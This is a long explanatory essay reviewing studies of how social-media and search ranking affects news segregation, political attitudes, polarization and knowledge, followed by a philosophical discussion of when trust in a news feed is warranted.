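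They measured how far liberals and conservatives had separate audiences. Suppose 100 conservatives and 100 liberals each read one of two stories. The first story has 80 conservative readers and 20 liberal ones, and the second has the reverse. The average conservative has read a story whose audience is 68% conservative, and the average liberal has read one whose audience is 32% conservative. The difference is the segregation index:

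segregation = 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36

The segregation index is 0 when liberals and conservatives read the same things and 1 when they share nothing. Suppose a newspaper's readers are half liberal and half conservative, but one of its stories is read mainly by liberals and another mainly by conservatives. An index calculated from newspapers instead of stories would be 0. González-Bailón and colleagues found more segregation between stories than between websites. Studies that report liberals and conservatives visiting the same sites can therefore miss a lot of separation.

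Ideological segregation on Facebook was high in the pool of available news, higher in what users saw, and highest in what they engaged with. Pages and Groups contributed more to it than friends did. A large set of sources had an almost entirely conservative audience, and there was no liberal equivalent. Of the political stories that Meta's fact-checkers had rated false, 97% had more conservative than liberal readers.

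This is the best evidence here for something like a filter bubble, since the news that reached users was more segregated than the pool, but it does not show that ranking was the main cause. Users had already created much of the segregation in the pool by choosing their friends, Pages and Groups, and they added more by choosing what to open. The ranking also learned from their earlier clicks, so it partly reflected their own choices too.

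Ronald Robertson and colleagues found something different when they studied Google Search. For *Users choose to engage with more partisan news*, they asked several hundred Americans to install a browser extension during the 2018 election and several hundred more during the 2020 election. The extension recorded the results Google showed them, the results they clicked on and the other pages they visited. The researchers scored each news site by whether Democrats or Republicans were more likely to share its links.

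In both years, the news participants clicked on and the news they visited across the web matched their own politics more closely than the results Google showed them. Unreliable news also made up a larger share of what they chose than of what Google showed.

This is evidence against a simple filter bubble in search, because users narrowed the selection more than Google did, but it does not show that Google's results were balanced. People also influence the results through their search terms. Someone who searches for "council waste" will get different pages from someone who searches for "library cuts". The scores apply to whole websites, so they don't capture differences between stories on the same site.

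### Posts that X's users did not ask for

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 that, unlike the previous two studies, asked people what they wanted to see. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten posts that the ranked feed would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Users then rated their posts in random order, without knowing which feed each came from, and said whether they wanted to see posts like them.

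Users liked the ranked posts very slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the ranked political posts less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranked feed's political posts were more partisan and more often hostile to the other side. The largest difference was in anger, which was much stronger in the ranked political posts (by 0.75 standard deviations).

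Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's posts by what the user had asked for. The new feed contained less anger and partisanship, but mostly because it dropped posts from the user's political opponents. It also contained less hostility towards the user's own side, but about as much as before towards the other side.

For political posts, engagement ranking showed users more posts from their opponents than they said they wanted, the opposite of a simple filter bubble. A feed re-ranked to follow their stated wishes would have been more like Pariser's bubble. However, the re-ranked feed could draw on only about 20 posts, half of which the engagement ranking had picked. Users might have accepted more posts from opponents if more of those posts had been civil.

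More recent evidence comes from the study of 715 American X users in autumn 2024, which found that the algorithmic feed favoured posts that clashed with users' values. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, used a standard list of 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security. Participants answered a survey about how much each value mattered to them, and a language model trained on human judgments estimated which values each post expressed. The researchers could then compare three rankings of the 19 values:

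- how important each value was to the user
- how often it appeared in posts from accounts the user followed
- how much it raised or lowered a post's chance of getting into the "For You" feed

A correlation of 1 between two of these rankings would mean that they were identical, and −1 that one was the reverse of the other. The correlation between users' own values and those in posts from accounts they followed averaged 0.30, so people had, on the whole, followed accounts that shared their values. The correlation between users' values and those the feed promoted was −0.15.

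The feed gave the biggest boost to posts about following rules, keeping society safe and preserving tradition. It demoted posts about caring, being dependable, concern for everyone and protecting nature.

The average correlation combines very different results for the two parties, −0.23 for Democrats and only −0.04 for Republicans. When the researchers repeated the study, they got −0.20 for Democrats and a slightly positive 0.04 for Republicans. A clash between the feed's ranking and users' values is therefore well supported for Democrats, but the ranking seems to have had almost no relation to Republicans' values. Members of both parties thought the feed was closer to their values than it was.

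Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible for the gap between the parties. Users' values correlated with those in the posts they liked and reposted (0.22 to 0.41), but hardly at all with those in the posts they replied to (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). This could explain the gap, since Democrats who argue with posts they dislike would be shown more of them. But the analysis covers only 961 individual reactions from 149 people, and only about 65 of those reactions were replies, so the researchers rightly call for an experiment to test the explanation.

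The finding is evidence against the idea that the feed simply gives people more of what they already value, but it does not show that X exposes them to the other side's news. The researchers measured how the feed chose among posts from accounts that users already followed. A Democrat who followed only Democrats could have produced the same result if the feed ranked those accounts' posts about public safety above their posts about caring for the poor. The correlation also describes only which posts the feed promoted, and a feed drawn from like-minded accounts can remain mostly like-minded even if the ranking somewhat favors posts that express other values.

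In experiments with 141 and 250 people, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested controls that let users choose how much weight a feed should give to each value. The feeds matched the users' values and differed substantially from the engagement-ranked ones. The re-ranking of Twitter posts suggests that such feeds could also contain fewer posts from political opponents.

### A slant that everyone gets

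A feed can also distort the news without any data about its user. Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026), in *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, tested this on YouTube during the 2022 French presidential campaign. From 17 January to 10 April, the day of the first round, they ran automated browsers with no viewing history. Each browser opened YouTube's French "National News" section, picked a video at random, watched it for about five minutes, and then let autoplay choose four more. Over about 12,000 sessions, the researchers recorded 1.31 million recommendations shown beside the videos.

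They sorted the 1,000 most recommended sources by type. The table gives the approximate number of recommendations at the first and last of the five videos.

| Source | First video | Fifth video |
|---|---|---|
| Television | 96,000 | 74,000 |
| Radio | 63,000 | 50,000 |
| Online news sites | 27,000 | 18,000 |
| Newspapers and magazines | 24,000 | 8,000 |
| YouTube creators and politicians' channels | 51,000 | 65,000 |

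Between the first video and the fifth, YouTube's recommendations of established news organisations fell by 29%, while those of creators and politicians rose by 27%. Recommendations of the printed press fell by two-thirds. After a browser had played a creator's video, the odds that YouTube would recommend another creator were about 4.6 times higher.

Figeac and colleagues conclude that YouTube favours creators over established journalism even before it has any data about the user. Their figures are better evidence of a drift away from established journalism over successive videos than of a bias against it at the start. Established organisations accounted for 80% of the classified recommendations beside the first video and still accounted for 70% beside the fifth.

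The researchers also labelled politicians' channels by party. Nearly all the recommendations went to channels of politicians they classed as far left, such as Jean-Luc Mélenchon, or far right, such as Florian Philippot. The moderate left, centre and moderate right together received 1,415. The paper gives a far-left total of 444,116, which seems too high, since all creators and politicians together received only about 300,000 recommendations across the five videos. A statistical model in the same paper uses about 88,000 for the far left. With either figure, the moderate parties' share was about 1% or less.

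The ranking may not have caused this imbalance. Figeac and colleagues did not measure how many videos each party had put on YouTube, and they acknowledge that the recommendations may reflect the supply. They found only five moderate-left channels and two centrist ones among the most recommended sources. They also labelled only politicians' own channels, so a centrist minister interviewed on television counted as television. Users could have seen many moderate politicians in the 74,000 to 96,000 television recommendations at each step.

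The audit shows a distortion different from a filter bubble, because the browsers had no history that YouTube could use for personalisation. Two neighbours with opposite politics could both open the news section and drift away from newspapers. If this left them poorly informed about the council, they would be in an epistemic bubble, but personalisation would not have caused it. Something similar may happen on X, where a randomised experiment found that the algorithmic feed demoted traditional news outlets, according to Nature Asia.

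Autoplay tailored recommendations somewhat within a session. After a far-left politician's video, the odds of another far-left recommendation were about seven times higher, and after a far-right politician's video, the odds of another far-right recommendation were about 14 times higher. But these two groups already dominated at the first video, and their dominance grew only slightly afterwards. The browsers never clicked, searched or stopped a video, so the results describe what YouTube offered rather than what French voters watched.

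### What readers of a news app opened

Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, examined the records of 1,583 users of a mobile news app from January to June 2026. The app asked users which topics interested them, produced a personalised list of articles and recorded which ones they opened. Park therefore had data on what the same people preferred, were offered and chose.

The topics people named as interests predicted what they read, but not very well. For 77% of users, the topic they opened most was among those they had named. When Park randomly swapped the lists of interests among users, the figure was still 62%, because many people name popular topics and read them. Much of users' other reading also fell outside the topics they had named.

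Where Park could make the comparison, only 11.3% of the articles people opened were on their personalised list for that day. A list of the same length drawn from that day's recommendations to all users would have contained 9.1% of the articles they opened. About 65% of all clicks came through the app's headline sections, and others came through topic pages and the home screen. Someone who inspected only the personalised list would therefore miss most of the routes by which people reached the news.

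At first sight, users also clicked on a much narrower range of topics than the app recommended. The most common topic made up 37% of all recommendations but 69% of all clicks.

Part of this difference arises simply because people open fewer articles than they are recommended. Someone who opens three articles cannot read about more than three topics, however varied the list of 50 they chose from. Park corrected for this by taking a random sample of each user's recommendations, the same size as the number of articles they had opened. On one measure of variety, the gap then almost disappeared for people with at least ten clicks. But among the 251 users with the fullest records, the top topic's share was still 7 percentage points larger in the articles they opened than in the matched sample.

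The corrected result is modest evidence that readers narrow their own news, but only by topic, because the gap for publishers did not hold up after the correction. The app had no reliable labels for political viewpoint, so the result cannot show whether people avoided opposing political views. Park also could not tell whether users had looked at the list before opening an article, or had scrolled far enough to see every item. A report on the library cuts in 20th place would be recorded as offered even to a user who stopped scrolling at the fifth item.

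## Whether feed ranking changes political beliefs

Researchers cannot tell from records of exposure whether a feed changes anyone's mind, because people who see a lot of partisan news may have been partisan already. They therefore run experiments, assigning users to different feeds at random. Large groups formed this way should be alike on average at the start, so a later difference in their opinions is probably due to the feed.

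Most of these experiments measure attitudes, such as which policies people care about. Many also measure affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Researchers often ask people to rate each party from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 degrees (warm). Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 20 has a gap of 60 degrees.

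### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let a team of academics and Meta employees experiment on the feeds of users who consented. The academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over what they published. The main experiments ran from 24 September to 23 December.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one, with more than 20,000 participants on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram. People with the chronological feed used the platforms less and saw more content from untrustworthy sources. But the researchers reported no significant change in affective polarization, issue polarization or political knowledge, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs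 school where Guess works.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, kept the ranking but demoted everything posted by friends, Pages and Groups that shared the user's politics. Among their 23,377 participants, like-minded sources supplied 54% of what the control group saw and 36% of what the treated group saw. Most of the replacement content came from sources with no clear leaning, whose share rose from 26% to 36%, while the share from sources with opposing politics rose from 21% to 28%.

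The researchers chose eight outcomes in advance, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. None changed measurably, and the researchers found no effect in any of 272 subgroup tests. The experiment was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. An effect of 0.12 would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile.

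The change to people's political reading was smaller than the total drop in like-minded posts. A typical treated user saw 92 like-minded posts a day instead of 143, but only about 7% of what a typical Facebook user saw was political. If the same was true of the missing posts, the treatment removed three or four political posts a day. Treated users were also more likely than the control group to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw.

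In another experiment from the same project, also run during the 2020 election, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*) removed about 70% of the posts from sources Meta had identified as repeatedly publishing misinformation. This had no measurable effect on participants' attitudes or beliefs, even among people who had previously seen many of these posts.

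In University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu points out that the treatment removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. A source also counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checkers had flagged it twice. Rizoiu cites an estimate that unflagged misleading posts about Covid vaccines had 46 times the total impact of flagged ones.

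### The ranking that changed during the study

Around the election, Meta made 63 emergency changes, known as "break-glass" measures, to slow the spread of claims about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) object that Guess and colleagues did not report these changes, which altered the ranked feed used as the control.

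Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% after the election. Guess and colleagues found that the share of posts from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological feed. If 100 of every 10,000 posts in the chronological feed came from these sources, the ranked feed would have had 59. If the emergency changes had cut the ranked feed's share by 24%, the ordinary ranking would have shown about 78. That is 22% fewer than in the chronological feed, roughly half the reduction that Guess and colleagues reported.

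That correction is probably too large, since the changes covered only part of the experiment. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, draws on a leaked memo he helped write for the congressional committee investigating the attack on the US Capitol. It describes 12 of the 63 measures. On 30 November, Meta withdrew one that demoted posts about voter fraud, and it withdrew several others in early December. The timing of most of the 63 is not public.

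Jackson reports that Guess and colleagues stand by their process and results, and had warned that their findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. They also acknowledged in the original paper that a different ranking system might have given different results.

The criticism most weakens the claim that Facebook's ranking protects users from misinformation. It weakens the null results on attitudes less, because nobody has shown that the ordinary feed would have changed attitudes. But it means that for several weeks, all three experiments compared their new feeds with a ranked feed that contained unusually little misinformation.

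### Switching ranking on

Another limitation of the Meta experiments is that their participants had used ranked feeds for years, so removing the ranking could reveal only effects that wear off once it is removed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both switching the ranking on and switching it off. They did not need the company's help, because X lets users choose between a ranked feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following".

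In the summer of 2023, the researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, asked which feed each normally used, and randomly assigned everyone to either the chronological feed or the ranked one. They paid participants to keep to the assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 85% said they did so always or most of the time. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 1,206 had normally used the chronological feed before the study and 3,759 the ranked one.

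The researchers could therefore make two comparisons. They compared people who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked feed with those who stayed on the chronological feed, and people who switched the other way with those who stayed on the ranked feed.

| Outcome after seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
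| Average share of policy priorities that match Republicans' | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Calls the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Has no positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching ranking on moved people to the right in every row of the table, while switching it off made no significant difference in any row. When the researchers combined all the questions about policies and current events into one index, switching ranking on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations to the right (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching ranking off did not undo this shift. It moved the index 0.02 to the right, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a leftward shift even a third as large as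 the shift from switching on.

However, neither switch had a significant effect on affective polarization or on which party participants said they supported. University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that opinions on current issues may shift more easily than political identities, which might take much longer than seven weeks to change.

### What X's ranking promoted

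Some participants also installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. A language model then labelled the posts by political leaning and type of account.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
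| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |

The biggest political change was in whose posts appeared in the feed. Posts from news organisations fell by more than half, while posts from activists on both sides became more common. The ranking favoured conservative posts more than liberal ones, but liberal posts were still nearly twice as common in the ranked feed, partly because the sample contained more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans.

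Gauthier and colleagues think X's owner, Elon Musk, did not necessarily order this tilt, though they say such effects can depend on an owner's preferences. They cite earlier research that found Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content before he bought the company. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist, commented on the study in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). He thinks the ranking promoted whatever was engaging, which happened to be more conservative in that country and year. If so, the same system could push users to the left elsewhere.

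### Why switching off might not undo the effect

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the ranked feed changing whom people follow. For example, a user sees a conservative activist's post in the ranked feed, likes it and follows the account. If the user later returns to the chronological feed, the activist's posts still appear there.

The researchers checked this by comparing the chronological feeds of people who had started on that setting. People who had then spent seven weeks on the ranked feed had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had stayed on the chronological setting. They found no such difference between the two groups that had started on the ranked feed.

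This explanation fits the results, but the evidence for it is weak. Only 556 of the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed let the researchers see which accounts they followed. The rise from 8.0% to 11.7% in the share following a conservative account therefore amounts to about ten people. Long-standing users of the ranked feed were also slightly less likely to follow a conservative account than people who had just switched to it, despite having had much longer to find one.

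The differences between parties are also puzzling. The ranked feed raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats, but only from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents. Yet most of the change in opinions was among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that conservative messages persuade people who are already sympathetic to them. If so, people's receptiveness would matter more than the amount of conservative content they see, but the sample is too small to test this reliably.

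Differences between the two groups of users might also explain the asymmetry. Users had picked their own starting feeds, and those on the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in hard news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics. They could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control, which might affect both the choice of feed and the response to a new one.

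So the size of the switch-on effect is uncertain, and the estimate comes from active users of one platform in one summer. X has since changed its ranking weights and added Grok. But the experiment undermines a common reading of the Meta results, that feed ranking doesn't change political beliefs. If people keep the accounts and opinions they picked up from a ranked feed, researchers who switch the ranking off will find no effect, even if it once had a large one. Nyhan and colleagues had raised a similar possibility, that more like-minded content might polarize people even if less of it does not depolarize them. Settling the question for Facebook would require an experiment on people who had not yet used its ranked feed.

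### Changing particular kinds of posts

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, which makes it a crude comparison. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, 2025), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues argue that the effect of a ranking depends on the content it promotes, so an algorithm that favours genuine political dialogue should polarize people less than one that favours demagoguery.

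Researchers built a browser extension that used a language model to find posts on X expressing hostility to the other party or anti-democratic attitudes. It then moved those posts up or down the feeds of 1,256 participants for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. People who saw fewer of the posts felt warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt colder. The effect was about 2 degrees on a 100-point scale. The gap between Americans' feelings about the two parties has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades, so the effect was equal to about three and a half years of that trend.

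In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, most of which promoted posts likely to appeal across party lines. On average, the alternatives reduced the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by about 1.5 degrees, and an overall index of affective polarization by 0.03 standard deviations. The browser extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants who also used their phones saw the normal ranking there, which probably made the effect smaller.

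These results are compatible with Gauthier and colleagues' finding that X's ranking did not affect affective polarization. Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts, whereas switching between X's two feeds also changes the mix of news, entertainment and activism. But a few months earlier, Milli and colleagues had found more partisan hostility in X's ranked feed than in its chronological one, so one might have expected at least a small effect. Perhaps the difference in hostility was too small to affect polarization over seven weeks.

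Experiments on video recommendations have found less effect on political opinions. Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a site that looked like YouTube and showed real YouTube videos. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, they made the recommendations either balanced or slanted towards one side. The slant affected which videos people watched but had no consistent effect on their policy opinions. The exposure was brief, and participants could not build up a list of followed accounts as people do on X, so the experiments could not have detected the kind of lasting effect that Gauthier and colleagues propose.

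### Effects on what people post

All of these experiments compare users who draw on the same supply of posts. David Clementson, a communication researcher at the University of Georgia, thinks this misses an important effect of ranking on the supply itself. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (2026), he argues that people notice which messages spread and write more like them, which gradually changes what is available for everyone to read.

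Suppose 20 of every 100 posts about the city council are insults, and the platform introduces a ranking that makes an insult three times as likely as any other post to appear in a feed. At first, insults make up 43% of the posts about the council that users see. Over the next year, authors learn that insults are shown more often, and insults rise to 40 of every 100 posts. Researchers then give half the users a chronological feed.

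| Situation | Share of insults among posts seen |
|---|---|
| Before the platform introduced ranking | 20% |
| Ranked feed, after authors have adapted | 67% |
| Chronological feed in the experiment, after authors have adapted | 40% |

The researchers would find that ranking raises the share of insults by 27 percentage points, from 40% to 67%. The full effect is 47 points, because the share would have stayed at 20% without the ranking. They would miss the other 20 points because both groups read posts by writers who had already adapted to the ranking.

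Feed ranking could therefore have larger effects on public debate even if short experiments find only small effects on individual users. Stray and colleagues also expect that their alternative rankings would reduce polarization more if a platform adopted them for everyone, partly because authors would then have a reason to change what they write.

Feed ranking may also affect people who never use the platform. Belén Laspra, a philosopher who commented on the X experiment for Science Media Centre Spain, notes that only about 21% of American adults say they use X, but that journalists and politicians are heavily represented among them and carry its topics into the traditional media. A participant with a chronological feed could therefore encounter the topics the ranked feed promotes on the evening news. This would again make the chronological group more like the ranked group than it would be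 if nobody used the ranking.

Clementson's article is a commentary, and the size of the supply effect is unknown. Authors plausibly respond to rewards, but many post for friends or out of conviction and may not adapt much. Researchers could test this by tracking what the same authors write before and after a platform changes its weights. X's cut to the reply weight would be a good case to study, since authors who had learned to provoke replies should gradually do so less.

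### Changed attitudes and lost knowledge

The X experiment does not establish that ranked feeds leave people worse informed. Asterisk's *Scapegoating the Algorithm* describes a widespread sense that the United States is in an "epistemic crisis", which is said to include false beliefs, political lies, polarized choices of news source and falling trust in institutions. These are different problems. According to the essay, 20% of Americans think vaccines are more dangerous than the diseases they prevent. Anyone who picked up that false belief from a feed would be worse informed, but someone who starts to rank crime above health care has not necessarily made a mistake.

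Suppose a voter switches to a ranked feed, sees many posts about burglaries and begins to care more about crime than about the library. The voter has learned something important if burglaries in the city have doubled, but has been misled if the feed has kept repeating the same three burglaries. A survey of policy priorities would record the same change in both cases.

Gauthier and colleagues did not test what participants knew. Their question about the Trump investigations comes closest, since whether prosecutors were trying to stop a campaign is partly a matter of fact, but they recorded people's answers without scoring them as right or wrong. Posts from activists may well be less accurate than those from news organisations. If so, the change in the feed is a reason to suspect harm, though the study did not measure it.

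A referee raised the same problem about Brady and colleagues' *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), an experiment on the social network Bluesky that tested whether engagement ranking gives people a false impression of how acceptable others find divisive political posts. To identify a false impression, researchers must also measure how acceptable others actually find the posts. The referee imagined that people with a chronological feed estimated this acceptability at 60 out of 100, and people with an engagement-ranked feed at 70. If the true figure were 85, the engagement-ranked feed would have made people's impressions more accurate.

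Knowledge can also change when attitudes do not. In a companion to their chronological-feed experiment, Guess and colleagues removed all reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds for three months in 2020. This did not significantly change polarization or political attitudes, but it reduced participants' knowledge of the news. In an earlier study, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who left became less polarized on political issues but also knew less about the news. Both studies would have missed the loss of knowledge if they had measured only polarization.

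The studies that did measure knowledge have mostly found little effect from ranking or from social media use. Guess and colleagues found no change in political knowledge when they switched ranking off, and Stray and colleagues found no change in news knowledge. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026) combined surveys with records of people's online activity during the 2020 election and the Covid-19 pandemic. People who used Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram more did not become significantly worse at telling true claims from false ones. The study was observational and measured how much people used the platforms, not how the platforms ranked posts.

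These results are evidence against the idea that ranking leads people to believe falsehoods, at least over a few months. They are weaker evidence about whether people miss information because ranking leaves it out. Stray and colleagues' result averages over five feeds, only one of which was designed to increase news knowledge. About a fifth of the treated participants got that feed. If it raised their knowledge by 0.1 standard deviations and the other feeds had no effect, the average would rise by about 0.02, which would be very hard to detect.

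News quizzes are also limited because researchers have to choose the questions. They usually ask about prominent stories, which people hear about from television and friends whatever their feed contains. If a ranking change hid every story about the local council, a user could still do equally well on such a quiz. Tests of whether people can tell true claims from false ones have the same limitation. Researchers show participants the claims, so they cannot use these tests to find out what participants would never have come across.

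The experiments also did not measure how well people's confidence fits their evidence. X's ranking showed both Democrats and other users more posts from activists on their own side, and this false corroboration could make them overconfident. Overconfidence would not move them to the left or the right, and they would still answer factual questions correctly when their beliefs were true.

Not seeing a report can mislead people in the same way. Suppose a user with a chronological feed had a 40% chance of seeing any given report from a news organisation. The ranked feed contained 58% fewer such posts, so if the chance fell in proportion, it would be about 17%. A user who was 50% confident that the council had cut the library budget, and then saw no report of it, should have lowered that confidence to 37.5% with the chronological feed but only to about 45% with the ranked one. Users who did not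 know that the ranking had removed so much news would lower their confidence as much as they did before, and would be too ready to conclude that the cut had not happened.

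## When trust in a news filter is warranted, and how much people have

People who assume that nothing happened because their feed didn't show it are depending on the feed to pass on important news. Philosophers disagree about whether to call this trust, and the answer affects how to read surveys in which people say they distrust systems they use every day.

### Reliance and trust

Relying on something means acting as if it will work. In 1986 the philosopher Annette Baier argued that trust involves more than this, since "trusting can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*). Someone whose alarm clock breaks may be disappointed, but would not be betrayed by it.

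People can also merely rely on each other. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen imagines a lecturer whose colleague walks past the office every day at five to twelve. The lecturer starts to treat this as the signal to go and teach. If the colleague doesn't appear one day, the lecturer has no grounds for complaint. But if the colleague had promised to knock and then forgot, the lecturer could reasonably feel betrayed.

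The philosopher Richard Holton points out that people can rely on something happening while doubting that it will, because relying on it only means planning as if it will.

Philosophers disagree about what distinguishes trust from mere reliance. Baier thought it was the expectation of goodwill. Onora O'Neill objected that patients can trust a doctor's professionalism without expecting goodwill. Katherine Hawley held that people trust someone when they believe that person has made a commitment and rely on them to keep it. Karen Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, held that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, including firms and government bodies.

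If only agents can be trusted, nobody can trust a simple ranking model, but users can trust the company that runs it. On Hawley's view, the company's commitments then matter. A user who never hears about the library cuts has grounds for feeling betrayed if the company promised to show the most important local news, but not if it promised only to show posts that users will enjoy.

### Trust as not questioning

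Nguyen describes another form of trust, which people can have in objects as well as agents. Someone who trusts a source on a subject in this sense has "an attitude of not questioning" what it delivers there. This means they tend to accept it immediately and to brush aside doubts about doing so. The attitude can be stronger or weaker, and good enough evidence can overcome it.

An experienced climber gives no thought to whether the rope will hold. A nervous beginner relies on the same rope just as much but does not yet trust it. Nguyen noticed the same difference in himself after another driver hit his car head-on. He still relied on other drivers and thought no worse of their intentions, but he could not stop worrying about them.

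Nguyen argues that people need this kind of trust because they don't have the time or attention to keep checking everything. In a 2021 New Statesman essay, he describes it as opening pipelines into the mind that are very efficient and dangerous. His example is a shopping list that he and his wife keep online. At the shop he buys whatever is on it, and half the time he cannot remember which of them added an item.

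He also trusts his phone's calendar, and when it shows nothing he assumes he has nowhere to be. A user who trusted a feed in this way would assume the council had done nothing important if no news about it appeared. The calendar deserves this trust because it contains every appointment he has entered and is designed to show them all, whereas a feed is designed to leave most posts out.

Nguyen reports that many philosophers find it bizarre to speak of being betrayed by an object. He replies that people do speak this way, for example about the ground after an earthquake, and that the feeling resembles the one people have when their memory starts to fail. For news filters, whether "betrayal" is the right word matters much less than whether people use a source warily or without a second thought, because that difference affects what they end up believing.

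### A user who calls the feed biased

Suppose Ana tells everyone that her feed is biased, but still checks it first thing every morning. On Baier's account, she probably relies on it without trusting it. She expects no goodwill from the company, so if she learned that the feed had filtered out news of the library cuts, she would feel annoyed but not betrayed.

On Nguyen's account, whether Ana trusts her feed depends on what she does with the posts. He imagines Esi, a memory researcher who studies how unreliable memory is and accepts that hers is unreliable too. But Esi never questions her recollection of what she had for breakfast, so she still trusts her memory. Ana trusts her feed in the same way if she calls it biased and then believes whatever it shows her.

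| What Ana does | If trust means expecting goodwill or a kept commitment | If trust means not questioning |
|---|---|---|
| Checks political posts before believing them, and expects nothing of the company | Relies on the feed | Distrusts the feed |
| Believes posts immediately, but expects nothing of the company | Relies on the feed | Trusts the feed |
| Believes posts immediately, and thinks the company has promised a fair selection | Trusts the company | Trusts the feed |

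Ana might also question the posts she sees but not how they were selected. She can look up a doubtful post, but nothing in her feed alerts her to a story that is missing. So she could check every claim she reads and still assume, without thinking about it, that she has seen the day's main news. Her complaint about bias and her morning habit don't show whether she assumes this.

Nguyen's account is better for predicting what Ana will believe, while Baier's and Hawley's are better for deciding whether she has a legitimate complaint against the company.

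### What warranted trust requires

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes justified trust from well-grounded trust. Trust is justified if it is rational, for example because it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded if its object is trustworthy. Someone fooled by a skilful fraud may have justified trust that is not well-grounded, while someone who picks a trustworthy news app because they like its logo has well-grounded trust that is not justified.

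Warranted trust in a news filter responds to whether the filter is trustworthy. The user trusts a good filter and would stop trusting it if it became bad.

Even if trusting means not questioning, people can check something before they trust it. Nguyen accepts that trust can begin with an investigation, and that new evidence can end it. A climber can inspect a rope on the ground and then forget about it on the wall. Similarly, a user could compare a feed with a newspaper for two weeks and then read the feed without worrying for several months.

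Unlike a rope, which often shows wear, a feed that has stopped showing council news looks much the same as before. Suppose a user thinks a feed is equally likely to have good or poor coverage. Over a year, 95% of feeds with good coverage would seem fine to their users, but so would 90% of those with poor coverage, because users can't see what is missing. Suppose also that 90% of feeds with good coverage would pass a two-week comparison with a local newspaper, but only 20% of those with poor coverage would.

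| Evidence | Chance if coverage is good | Chance if coverage is poor | Confidence that coverage is good, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feed has seemed fine for a year | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| The feed passes a two-week comparison | 90% | 20% | 82% |

With these figures, a year of satisfied use provides almost no evidence of coverage. Nothing about the feed will prompt the user to repeat the comparison, so they have to plan to do so.

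Warranted trust is even harder when users can't see a company's aims. Trusting a source means depending on both its ability and its motivation to do what is expected of it. Users may know that a ranking model is very good at predicting replies without knowing whether the company wants the feed to inform anyone.

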